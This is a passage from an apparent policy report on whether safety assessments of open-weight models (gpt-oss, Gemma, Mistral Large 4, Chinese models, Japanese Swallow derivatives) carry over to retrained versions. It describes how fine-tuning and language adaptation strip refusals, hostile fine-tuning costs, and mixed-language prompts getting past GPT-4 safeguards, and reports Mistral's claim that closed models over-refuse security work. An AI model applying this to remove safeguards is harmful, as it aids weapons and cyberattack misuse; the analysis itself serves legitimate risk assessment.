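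METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for a High rating. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement, then that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. The missing criteria matter because o3, which scored just above gpt-oss in most comparisons, was close to High according to METR. It had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests (all but ProtocolQA). A developer adapting gpt-oss can therefore see that the retrained version was below the limit, but not by how much, or how much more capable a derivative would have to be to change the rating.

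### What the test covers in a derivative

OpenAI removed the refusals from the version it tested, so the test covers derivatives that have lost theirs. Such derivatives could still cause less severe harm, since OpenAI tested only for severe risks. OpenAI warns in the model card that developers may need to add safeguards to match the protection in its own products.

OpenAI's test also covers some added capability. Wallace and colleagues recognise that harmless training in science or cybersecurity can produce hazardous skills as a by-product. A derivative stays within the range OpenAI examined if its skills grow no more than they did under OpenAI's targeted training. That range depends on the training method as well as the budget, and OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, whereas language adaptation usually begins with continued pretraining.

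The imagined attacker could afford this kind of training. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b on trillions of tokens. If that means at least two trillion, training on another 100 billion would take at most about 105,000 hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $315,000, well within a budget of millions. Continued pretraining on trillions of tokens could exceed that budget, and the test is even less relevant to it.

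The paper has one piece of evidence on whether more biology text would help. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. With refusals removed from both, the two performed about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that pretraining gpt-oss on more biology might not quickly gain an attacker much. But the comparison was between two different models, and nobody continued the pretraining of gpt-oss. They list the lack of continued pretraining as a limitation, noting that restoring the filtered documents might add capability that reinforcement learning did not. Other researchers have directly tested the effect of restoring filtered knowledge.

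METR describes a case that OpenAI's scenario leaves out, in which a biology start-up retrains gpt-oss extensively, with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker, and then publishes the weights for others to develop further. The start-up need not intend any harm. A national language project with a large scientific corpus could retrain and release the model in the same way.

OpenAI also did not report hazard tests in several languages. The model card's table of 14 languages covers general knowledge, using professional translations of a test on which gpt-oss-120b scored 90.0% in English:

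| Language | Score at the highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|
| Indonesian | 84.3% |
| Japanese | 83.5% |
| Hindi | 82.2% |
| Swahili | 72.3% |
| Yoruba | 62.4% |

If these gaps are roughly similar in other subjects, an Indonesian adaptation would give its users little beyond what the original model already offers, while a Yoruba adaptation could make much more of the model's existing knowledge usable.

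Chemistry is another gap because OpenAI rates "Biological and Chemical" capability together but reports only biology test results for the category. Under its framework, it prioritises biology as the more severe danger and uses those results as indicators for the whole category. A derivative trained on a large body of chemical literature could gain abilities that biology tests would not detect.

Better tools could raise the model's worst-case capabilities without any retraining. OpenAI gave the model fairly simple software for browsing and running commands, and Wallace and colleagues expect that more elaborate scaffolding could improve the results. Many of the hacking attempts failed because the model managed long tasks poorly, so an adaptation that made it a better general assistant might also make it a better hacker. Developers who adapt the model can now also train it on the answers of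 much stronger models. OpenAI tried this for cybersecurity with answers from a precursor of o3 and saw little benefit, but that result applies only to the teacher models available in 2025.

The comparison models became outdated during the assessment. SecureBio had used DeepSeek R1-0528 as the strongest open model available, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before OpenAI finished. OpenAI added them to its internal tests, and the results strengthened its argument that gpt-oss would contribute little new. By 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A gpt-oss derivative therefore probably adds less to what is available now than it would have in 2025. But Wallace and colleagues share the concern that small steps by successive developers could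 add up to a dangerous level.

### OpenAI's rules for open weights

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) provides for this kind of test. OpenAI tries to measure the full capability that an attacker could extract, and it names fine-tuning as the appropriate method when it plans to release the weights. Publishing the weights of an existing model also requires a new assessment if the earlier reports would no longer apply. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, and it promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve.

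Before deployment, a High model must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The framework's examples of protection against malicious users are refusals that withstand attack, monitoring of use, and limiting access to trusted people. OpenAI can't monitor use or limit access once the weights are public, and in its experiment it reduced refusals almost to zero. In practice, OpenAI would find it very hard to justify an open release of a High model under these rules.

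OpenAI may, however, lower its requirements if another developer releases a High model without comparable safeguards. It must first determine that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. An open model released this way could be above the limit from the start, and a worst-case test would then provide no assurance that its derivatives stay below it.

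Under the framework, when OpenAI fine-tunes or distils a model that was below High, the new model ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. Like Meta's inheritance rule, this rule applies to the company's own models.

OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework has no specific rule on open weights and says only that safety measures take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy". It commits OpenAI to documenting the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might fail. Developers adapting an open-weight model would find a list of those conditions very useful, but the framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing one.

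These rules may soon change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes, as background, an incident involving Hugging Face and early evidence that a model called Astra might reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. The revision responds to concerns about controlling OpenAI's own models during training and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) likewise describes sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

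There is little evidence that testing models after hostile fine-tuning has become standard practice. Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier model besides gpt-oss that had been tested this way, and Meta did not mention such a test in its announcement of Muse Spark Open.

### Whether the worst case makes reassessment unnecessary

The argument for exempting benign derivatives from separate assessment is that a model that stays below the limit after experts have tried to make it dangerous should also stay below it after someone has taught it Malay. Suppose the limit is 60 points on a biology test, the original model scores 50 with refusals removed, and targeted retraining raises its score to 54. A developer who trains the original on Malay news and textbooks would have to add more than 10 points unintentionally to exceed the limit, although specialists trying to raise the score added only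 4. The hostile test therefore shows how hard it is to gain those 10 points.

There are also practical reasons to accept the argument. OpenAI's test required biologists, private data and training systems that few developers adapting the model have. Requiring every small language project to repeat it would stop many harmless projects and rarely uncover anything. An attacker who wants a version of gpt-oss without refusals can also make one from the original, so a derivative that has lost its refusals mainly saves the attacker some work.

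But it holds only under certain conditions:

- The original developer based its release decision on the retrained model's scores, and the derivative comes from that model or a less capable one in the same family.
- The adaptation adds no more hazardous capability than the hostile training did. A large corpus of biology, chemistry or security texts that the original lacked makes this doubtful.
- The margin below the limit is large enough to absorb later improvements in tools and training methods.
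- The original already worked well in the target language, or the threat scenario does not depend on how many people can use the model.
- The original developer tested for the hazard in question.

An Indonesian version of gpt-oss trained on general web text meets the first condition and probably the second and fourth. The third is uncertain for every derivative of gpt-oss, because OpenAI has not published its thresholds and o3 was close to them. A Korean version trained on millions of biomedical papers might fail the second condition even if its developer wanted only to help doctors. The same is true of METR's biology start-up. An exemption should therefore depend on what the developer adds to the model rather than on the developer's intentions.

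A developer can check part of this with little effort by giving the original and the derivative the same public biology questions, in English and with refusals removed. If the scores are nearly the same and the other conditions hold, the developer can reasonably rely on OpenAI's test for biology. If the derivative scores much higher, it would need a new assessment, whatever the purpose of the training.

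## What Google, Mistral and Chinese developers assess before releasing weights

A developer adapting a model can rely on the original assessment only if someone has published it. OpenAI described its test of gpt-oss in detail, but many language-adapted models are based on other companies' models. ABEJA and ELYZA built theirs on Alibaba's Qwen, and researchers have adapted Mistral's models to Italian. Developers can also retrain Google's Gemma, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM.

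### Google's capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets Critical Capability Levels for severe misuse. Without mitigations, a model at such a level could create a heightened risk of severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a model reaches the level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google measures this help against a baseline without generative AI, so the level does not rise when other companies release stronger models. Version 3.1 adds a lower Tracked Capability Level for CBRN attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

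Google considers a model below these levels acceptable to deploy because it should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to an attack. That judgement, like Meta's "moderate or lower" rating, would still hold for a derivative that stopped refusing harmful requests, but not necessarily for one that gained hazardous capability.

How much capability a derivative could safely gain depends on how far the original model is below a critical level. Google sets an alert threshold to warn that a model may reach that level before the next assessment. The gap between the threshold and the critical level is a safety buffer, so a derivative could gain some capability without reaching the critical level. But Google chooses the buffer to suit its own testing schedule, and it cannot know how much capability training on another organisation's corpus will add. It tries to test models with the scaffolding,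 computing power and "other augmentations" that people are likely to use. Its examples do not include retraining, although Google acknowledges that other people may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities.

Google warns that releasing a model's weights may let people remove any safeguard trained into it. It may still release a model above a critical level if it judges that the benefits of open weights outweigh the risks and that mitigations have made the remaining risk acceptable. Its examples of mitigations include account moderation, user verification and monitoring, none of which Google can apply to a downloaded copy. It may also consider whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, because it expects its own release to add little risk if they are. A model released under these conditions would already be above the critical level before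 a developer adapted it, leaving no safety margin.

Like Meta and OpenAI, Google has a rule for modified versions of its own models. It repeats the full assessment if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and if the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the original risk. To decide, Google looks at the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It may then run a light version of its hazard tests.

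An adapting developer could easily copy this procedure, but general benchmarks can miss gains in specialised areas. Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B looked unchanged on an English benchmark even though it had improved on Japanese culture. A model that had learned from a Japanese virology archive might also look unchanged on an English benchmark.

### Gemma 3

*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Google tested the models' knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear risks with multiple-choice questions, and their knowledge of chemical hazards with a similar test. Google concluded that the models' knowledge was low but did not publish the scores, so a developer adapting Gemma 3 cannot tell how far it was from a worrying score. The models may also have known more than their scores showed, because Google ran its safety tests on the instruction-tuned versions, which may refuse to answer, and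 does not explain how it counted refusals.

Google deliberately kept the testing short because it holds that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about less capable ones. It reserves deeper assessment for models that may present a heightened risk. It asked the weapons questions because Gemma 3 had improved in science and mathematics. The report's safety section describes no test of whether the model could help with cyberattacks, and given this policy Google may well have chosen not to run one.

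The principle could also help developers who adapt open-weight models. If Google has thoroughly tested a closed Gemini model and found it below a critical level, a Gemma derivative that is weaker in the relevant skills should be below that level too. The developer would have to compare those skills directly, because a derivative can be far behind Gemini in general ability and still answer questions about the contents of one national archive more accurately. The principle fails if Google accepted the Gemini model because of safeguards on its own servers, which a derivative would not have.

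Google also argued that releasing Gemma 3 would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models already existed. The argument also holds for most Gemma 3 derivatives, but it is weaker for a language that the larger models handle badly, because an adapted Gemma could be the most capable model its speakers can use.

### Gemma 4

Google published less about weapons for Gemma 4, although the model is much more capable. The safety section of *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers Google's content policies, which prohibit child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google reports minimal violations at every model size. The section includes no scores for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

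Google ran these tests "without safety filters", which are usually separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Turning them off leaves the refusals trained into Gemma 4 in place, so this is not a pre-mitigation assessment. Those refusals are presumably a large part of why the model rarely broke the policies. A derivative with weaker refusals would break the policies more often, so these results do not carry over to it.

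By the reasoning Google applied to Gemma 3, the new model needed a weapons test even more. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the model card, gives these scores for the largest model in each generation:

| Test | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 42.4% | 84.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 29.1% | 80.0% |
| MMMLU, general knowledge in several languages | 70.7% | 88.4% |

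Gemma 4 can reason at length before answering, whereas Google ran Gemma 3 without such a mode. This difference may explain part of the improvement, and an attacker could use the mode too.

Google may have tested Gemma 4 for weapons-related capabilities without publishing the results. Google DeepMind claims on the model card that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini, and in the technical report Google mentions upholding the commitments in its Frontier Safety Framework. A regulator could ask Google for any results that exist, but if Google never ran the tests, somebody else would have to run them. Either way, a developer adapting the model cannot work out the margin from the public documents alone. The technical report also cites the framework's original 2024 announcement, so it is unclear whether Google checked Gemma 4 against the lower CBRN level added in version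 3.1.

Google released both pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The pretrained version was not trained to refuse requests, so the low rate of policy violations would not apply to it even before anyone adapted it. Google trained the models on text in more than 140 languages but claims ready-to-use support for only about 35. It does not break down its safety results by language.

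*Gemma 4 Technical Report* encourages developers to monitor for bias, follow local privacy rules and add content safeguards that suit their products. Google offers a Responsible Generative AI Toolkit to help them do this. None of this advice involves repeating CBRN tests on a retrained model, and developers would struggle to do so anyway, because the CBRN questions Google used for Gemma 3 were mostly internal.

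Google also promises to monitor how people use its open models. When it released Gemma 3, it had received no reports of malicious use of earlier versions. But like Meta, it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral launched a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. The model has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion at a time. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that the weights would follow once security tests were complete, and that Mistral stressed the model's high scores in safety and security. "Security tests" could mean anything from testing resistance to manipulated prompts to assessing whether the model can help with weapons, so the phrase alone does not establish that Mistral assessed severe risk.

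Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral also trained the model for three more weeks before releasing the weights on 29 October, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Any test results from the preview might therefore not hold for the released model, even before an outside developer changed it.

Mistral presents Large 4's cybersecurity ability as a selling point. According to ITPro, Mistral claims that the model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 security-competition challenges, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task. Mistral argues that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that closed models' safety filters block this work. The argument is reasonable, but attackers also need to find and test flaws.

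A model that seldom refuses security work has few refusals that adapting it to Korean or Hindi could weaken. Its release assessment would therefore have to show that its full security ability is acceptable whoever uses it. Mistral's 93% is above the 75% that leads to harder tests at Meta, but it comes from different exercises, so Meta's threshold does not apply directly. A developer adapting the model would learn more from what Mistral did after seeing such a high score than from the score itself.

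The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral among the companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreed at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, but had not yet published a safety framework. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that Mistral provided a framework for moderating users' inputs but no further capability testing. It also cites a report that Mistral had committed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code encourages developers of open models to document them clearly and tell downstream users about risks, which could eventually give developers who adapt the models more information.

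The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last and gave it a failing grade. The index grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment. It came out in July, before the release of Large 4, and a company's overall grade cannot show whether the company tested a particular model.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai

DeepSeek received a failing grade in the same index. METR listed Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral among the signatories that had not published a framework by December 2025. Neither source shows whether DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba or Moonshot tested their recent models for help with weapons. A company without a framework can still run such tests privately. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta had a framework but published no assessment under it for a series of open models in 2025.

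Chinese regulation gives developers more reason to test for prohibited content than for help with weapons. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on problems specific to advanced models, such as testing for unexpected behaviour. A developer could therefore do a good deal of safety testing without measuring whether its model helps someone grow a pathogen. Google's published safety results for Gemma 4 do not include this measurement either.

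### Tests by outsiders

Other organisations have tested some of these models, usually to compare them with their own. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking but did not retrain those three models, so its results give only a minimum estimate of what their derivatives could do. Even so, in SecureBio's tests the DeepSeek model nearly matched a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had tried to make dangerous.

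Reflection AI's trial provides some evidence on Kimi K3, but only ten novices used the model, and one of them accounted for most of the group's score. It is unclear whether that user's result was due to luck or unusual ability, or was an early sign of a real risk.

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, covers newer models in cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives the results for the three tests in its Cyber Index:

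| Model | CyberGym-E2E-AA | CWE-Bench-AA | DeepsecBench-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 82% | 51% | 16% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74% | 56% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 63% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 58% | 27% |

The two closed models declined some of the tasks. Astra scored zero on the first test but had the highest score of the four on the other two, so its zero reflects its refusals more than its ability. If Astra's weights were public, an assessment based on that zero would not measure what a derivative could do once it had lost those refusals. The two open models' scores on the same test are closer to their actual ability, and a developer adapting them could use those scores as a starting point. But Artificial Analysis tests general security skills and doesn't set a limit for safe release. It also tested the preview of Large 4, which Mistral then trained further.

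Outside tests also go out of date quickly. By October 2026, Tom's Hardware was comparing Large 4 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A developer adapting one of these models could not rely on results for the 2025 models, because a newer model may have more knowledge and refuse different requests.

### Starting from a model without a public assessment

If no assessment of the original model is public, a developer adapting it does not know how much hazardous capability the original has or what limit the original developer considered safe, so it cannot calculate the margin between them. It can measure part of that capability by running the public WMDP questions on a version of the original that has had its refusals removed. It then has to decide what score would be too high. At Meta and OpenAI, senior staff with access to specialists and private tests make that decision.

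The derivative's developer can compare it with the original on the same hazard questions, even if nobody has assessed the original. But equal scores would show only that the adaptation added little risk. If the original was already dangerous, the derivative would be too, and the developer would have released it under its own name without anyone having measured the danger.

An adapting developer could also consider the published evidence when choosing a base model. At least five Chinese open models scored higher than the Large 4 preview on Artificial Analysis's general index, and a project that wants the best Vietnamese model has good reason to start with one of them. Starting with gpt-oss might mean accepting a weaker model, but one with a documented worst-case test in biology and cybersecurity. That choice makes more sense for a developer whose corpus includes many biology or security texts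 than for one training on news and fiction.

The table below shows the public evidence for each developer. "Unclear" marks points that this evidence does not settle, and any of these companies may have run tests that it has not published.

| Developer and model | Public evidence on severe risk | Does it depend on refusals? | Retrained version tested? | Instructions to adapting developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
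| Google, Gemma 3 | Google rates CBRN knowledge as low, without scores | Possibly | None reported | General advice to match safeguards to each use |
| Google, Gemma 4 | Content-policy results only | Yes | None reported | Advice on bias, privacy and content safeguards |
| Mistral, Large 4 | Cybersecurity scores; no framework by December 2025 | Very little in cybersecurity | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek, R1-0528 | Tests by OpenAI and SecureBio | Partly; OpenAI tried to get round refusals | Not by OpenAI | Unclear |
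| Alibaba, Qwen 3 Thinking | Tests by OpenAI | Partly; OpenAI tried to get round refusals | Not by OpenAI | Unclear |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 and K3 | Tests of K2 by OpenAI; Reflection AI's trial of K3 with ten novices | Partly for K2; unclear for K3 | Not by OpenAI for K2; unclear for K3 | Unclear |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | Cybersecurity scores from Artificial Analysis; no framework by December 2025 | Probably very little in cybersecurity | Unclear | Unclear |

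## Japanese models built on Llama and other open weights

Swallow is a family of Japanese-English language models that the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, a Japanese national research institute, build by retraining other organisations' open-weight models. The project began in December 2023 with a derivative of Meta's Llama 2, and AIST lists later versions built on models from Mistral, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. By February 2026 people had downloaded Swallow models 2.3 million times, according to Swallow LLM's *Open Japanese LLMs from academic research and development*. The team publishes its training recipes, so readers can follow a derivative from the original weights to release and see where the original model's refusals could disappear.

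### The recipe for Llama 3.1 Swallow

The Swallow LLM team released Llama 3.1 Swallow in October 2024 in 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions. The team's *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024) describes how they applied the usual continued pretraining and instruction tuning to Meta's pretrained models.

For continued pretraining, it used about 200 billion tokens (fragments of text) from Japanese and English web pages, Wikipedia in both languages, translated sentence pairs, mathematical material and computer code. For the Japanese web text, the team started with 254.7 billion pages that Common Crawl collected between 2013 and 2023. It found 8.3 billion pages in Japanese and removed near-copies, which left 1.9 billion. It then trained a classifier to pick out pages that resembled Wikipedia articles on academic subjects.

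In a trial on the older Llama 3 8B, the classifier and revised filtering rules together raised the score on JMMLU, a Japanese test of academic knowledge, from 45.7 to 48.4. These filters select for quality and educational value, and the team does not describe any step that screens for hazardous content.

The English text and the code help the model keep its existing skills. The first Swallow 7B scored 6.1 points lower than Llama 2 on average across English tests. With a better mixture of data, Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B lost 0.6 points, and the 70B model gained 1.4.

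For instruction tuning, the team took prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and machine-translated them into Japanese. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct generated six answers to each prompt, and a smaller Llama model selected the best. The team also used synthetic questions and answers. For version 0.3, in December 2024, the team took its answers from Google's Gemma 2 27B instead and left out English examples.

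These answers may have included some refusals. If a user in the collection asked for something harmful and Llama declined, Swallow would have learned to decline the same request in Japanese. But the selection step could have removed refusals if the judging model rated compliant answers higher. The team does not report how many refusals the final data contained.

### Where refusals can disappear

The October models could not inherit Meta's refusals because they started from pretrained versions that had not been trained to refuse. A month later, the team changed the starting point for its small chat model but kept almost the same name. According to the model card, also titled *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024), Llama-3.1-Swallow-8B-Instruct-v0.2 started from Meta's instruction-tuned version, which had been through safety training.

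Later versions vary in the same way, and most used more text. Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow v0.5* gives about 210 billion tokens for the June 2025 model. *Llama-3.3-Swallow-70B-Instruct-v0.4*, a hosting company's description, gives about 315 billion for a larger model that Swallow LLM built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. In February 2026 the team released derivatives of gpt-oss and Qwen3 (*GPT-OSS Swallow*, 2026; *Qwen3 Swallow*, 2026).

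| Swallow version | Starting point | Tokens of continued pretraining | Original refusals to inherit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, v0.1 | Pretrained | About 200 billion | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, v0.2 | Instruction-tuned | About 200 billion | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B, v0.4 | Instruction-tuned | About 315 billion | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, v0.5 | Pretrained | About 210 billion | No |
| Qwen3 8B and 30B | Pretrained | 200 billion | No |
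| Qwen3 32B | Fully trained by Alibaba | 200 billion | Yes |
| gpt-oss 20B and 120B | Fully trained by OpenAI | About 400 billion | Yes |

Developers who adapt a model cannot always start from its pretrained version. OpenAI never published one for gpt-oss, and Alibaba did not publish one for Qwen3 32B, so the Swallow team had to start from models that had already been through the companies' post-training.

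A derivative of such a model does not necessarily keep the original's refusals. The text used in continued pretraining probably contains very few examples of anyone declining a dangerous request. The GPT-OSS Swallow team added example conversations and worked solutions to the corpus to preserve the model's dialogue and reasoning skills. These examples may also have helped preserve refusals, since gpt-oss wrote the answers and would have declined some harmful prompts.

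Instruction tuning can then strengthen or weaken the refusals that remain. Swallow LLM's model card, *GPT-OSS-Swallow* (2026), lists about 1.1 million examples for this stage. Around 600,000 are general conversations in Japanese and English, and 500,000 cover mathematics, programming and science. The answers again came from gpt-oss-120b, so the derivative may have relearned some of the original's refusals by imitation.

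In the last stage, the team used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and rewarded the model only for a correct final answer. It also dropped a term that such training often includes to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. Nothing in this stage rewarded refusals, though neither choice was aimed at reducing them. Qwen3 Swallow 8B's scores also rose on science questions and programming, which it had not practised during reinforcement learning. The team tracked how these skills changed from stage to stage but did not report a similar comparison for refusals.

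### What the team tells users about safety

The GPT-OSS Swallow team warns on the model card that its models "have not been tuned to ensure outputs align with human intent and safety considerations". It used the same wording for Llama 3.1 Swallow in 2024. Given this warning, readers should not count on the models to refuse anything, whether or not they inherited refusals from Meta or OpenAI.

The warning does not address what the model could help a malicious user do. The card for Llama 3.1 Swallow lists ten Japanese tests, nine English tests and one conversation test, covering skills such as translation, summarising, mathematics and programming. None of them measures refusals or knowledge related to weapons. The team's account of GPT-OSS Swallow also reports only useful abilities.

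The team does other safety work. ABCI's *最先端AIモデルの研究開発*, a summary of the project's supercomputer use in fiscal year 2025, mentions research on making language models safer. A government-funded project on AI safety also supported the Qwen3 models. But a user who wants to know whether a particular Swallow model is safe needs results for that model.

How much this gap matters depends on the original model. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with its refusals almost entirely removed, so its assessment already accounts for the possibility that a derivative like GPT-OSS Swallow loses them. The Swallow team built the first Llama 3.1 Swallow models before Meta published its 2025 framework. Those models started without refusals, so any assurance that depended on how Meta's chat models behaved never applied to them. For Qwen3, the only public evidence discussed above is OpenAI's comparison, which did not include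 retraining.

### Refusals after harmless training

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Until then the obvious worry had been attackers training models on harmful examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites their work to support the broader claim that this weakening is "a structural property of fine-tuning itself". On this view, weight changes that help with a new task can also disturb the weights that produce refusals, even if the new data contains nothing objectionable.

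The same paper notes that research on continued training has mostly focused on keeping models from forgetting tasks. Two common methods are replaying old training examples and limiting how far important weights can move. Swallow's mixture of English text, mathematics and code serves a similar purpose. The mathematics can help protect a model's arithmetic, but the mixture would protect refusals only if it also included examples of them, or if refusals happened to depend on the same weights as arithmetic. A good score on an English knowledge test is therefore weak evidence that an adapted model still declines harmful requests.

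In *Tongue-Tied*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) took safety-trained models and fine-tuned them on languages new to them, including synthetic ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports that the models became less safe even when all the training data was harmless. The review suggests that learning to connect a new language to existing knowledge interferes with the safety training, and warns that developers adapting models to African languages could see the same effect unless they renew that training.

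This experiment is closer to Swallow's case than Qi's work is, because the models were learning a language, but there are still substantial differences. Llama could already process some Japanese, whereas a synthetic language is entirely new to a model. Swallow's continued pretraining also uses far more text than fine-tuning usually does, and the team follows it with instruction tuning on answers from models that refuse harmful requests. The experiment is a good reason to test whether an adapted model still refuses such requests, but it cannot be used to estimate how many refusals Swallow lost.

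The closest available comparison involves an earlier version. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) reports August 2024 tests of 12 models in use in Japan, including Llama-3-Swallow-8B-Instruct and Meta's own Llama 3 8B Instruct. Each model answered 183 questions in Japanese that called for a careful answer. Three people graded every answer on a five-point scale, where 1 and 2 meant a safety violation and 5 meant a safe and very helpful answer.

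NII-LLMC (2025), the language-model centre at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, gives the resulting order:

| Model | Rank by human graders | Rank by automatic grader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Swallow-70B-Instruct | 7 | 7 |
| Llama-3-Swallow-8B-Instruct | 9 | 10 |
| Llama-3-ELYZA-JP-8B | 10 | 11 |
| Meta Llama 3 8B Instruct | 11 | 9 |

The human graders rated both small Japanese derivatives slightly above Meta's model, while the automatic grader rated them slightly below it. NII-LLMC found that the two methods disagreed only about models whose scores did not differ significantly. The test therefore gives no good evidence that adaptation made Llama 3 8B safer or less safe in Japanese.

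That is mildly reassuring, but the comparison leaves out the cases where a loss would be easiest to see. Suzuki and colleagues asked their questions only in Japanese, while Meta had done most of its refusal training in English. A derivative could have lost many of its English refusals and still matched the original on this test. The questions were also straightforward ones an ordinary user might ask. The team deliberately excluded expert users who want help with something dangerous, the kind of user that matters most in a release assessment.

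Testing each language separately may not be enough for a bilingual model. The review of low-resource languages describes an experiment by Song and colleagues in which prompts that mixed several languages got past GPT-3.5's safeguards 67% of the time and GPT-4's 40% of the time. Those models are old, and no one had adapted them to a new language. But many people mix languages in everyday speech, so users could give an adapted model such prompts without trying to get past its safeguards.

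### Restoring refusals

Developers who adapt a model can retrain it to refuse, and the best Japanese evidence suggests that they need few examples to do so. Suzuki and colleagues had people write 1,800 sensitive questions in Japanese, each with a reference answer. They instruction-tuned LLM-jp-13B, a Japanese model, on about 132,000 ordinary examples, with and without the questions and answers they had set aside for safety training. GPT-4 graded the answers to 336 further questions and rated the model's general usefulness on a scale of 1 to 10.

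| Instruction data | Answers with a safety violation | Acceptable answers | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 44.5% | 43.6% | 3.64 |
| With 1,464 safety examples | 27.4% | 59.5% | 3.84 |
| With the same examples repeated 16 times | 15.3% | 71.9% | 3.81 |

When the team used each safety example once, the examples made up about 1% of the data and reduced violations by more than a third. Repeating them brought the total reduction to about two-thirds, with no loss of general usefulness.

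The training and test questions came from the same collection and covered the same categories, so the model may have improved less on other kinds of harmful requests. The exact rates are also uncertain. NII-LLMC found that automatic grading reproduced the order of the 12 models but not their absolute scores. It gave top marks too readily, and its judgments of whether an answer was a violation fairly often differed from those of human graders. LLM-jp-13B is also not a derivative of Llama, so the experiment shows that Japanese safety examples can train refusals, but not how well they repair refusals that adaptation has damaged.

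Translating an English safety dataset would be cheaper, but it would miss local problems. About 27% of the questions in AnswerCarefully involve something specific to Japanese culture, although nobody had told the writers to include it. One is a request for well-paid *yami-baito*, "shady part-time jobs" that can draw people into crime. A model trained on American examples might not recognise that request as sensitive.

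Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The usefulness test in AnswerCarefully would have detected a general decline in helpfulness, but it was not designed for borderline questions, which resemble harmful ones but have acceptable answers. Suzuki and colleagues planned to add such questions. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) presents a method that finds the parts of a model that handle safety across languages and concentrates safety training there. In examples from three languages with less training data, including Swahili and Korean, the retrained model declined harmful requests that the original had answered. On XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses safe requests that sound dangerous, its refusal rate stayed close to the original's.

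Some Japanese developers use weight merging instead, usually to restore conversational skill rather than refusals. They take the weights of an instruction-tuned model and subtract those of the pretrained model it came from. The difference, called a chat vector, represents what the later training changed. They then add it to the weights of the adapted model:

adapted chat model = adapted model + (instruction-tuned model − pretrained model)

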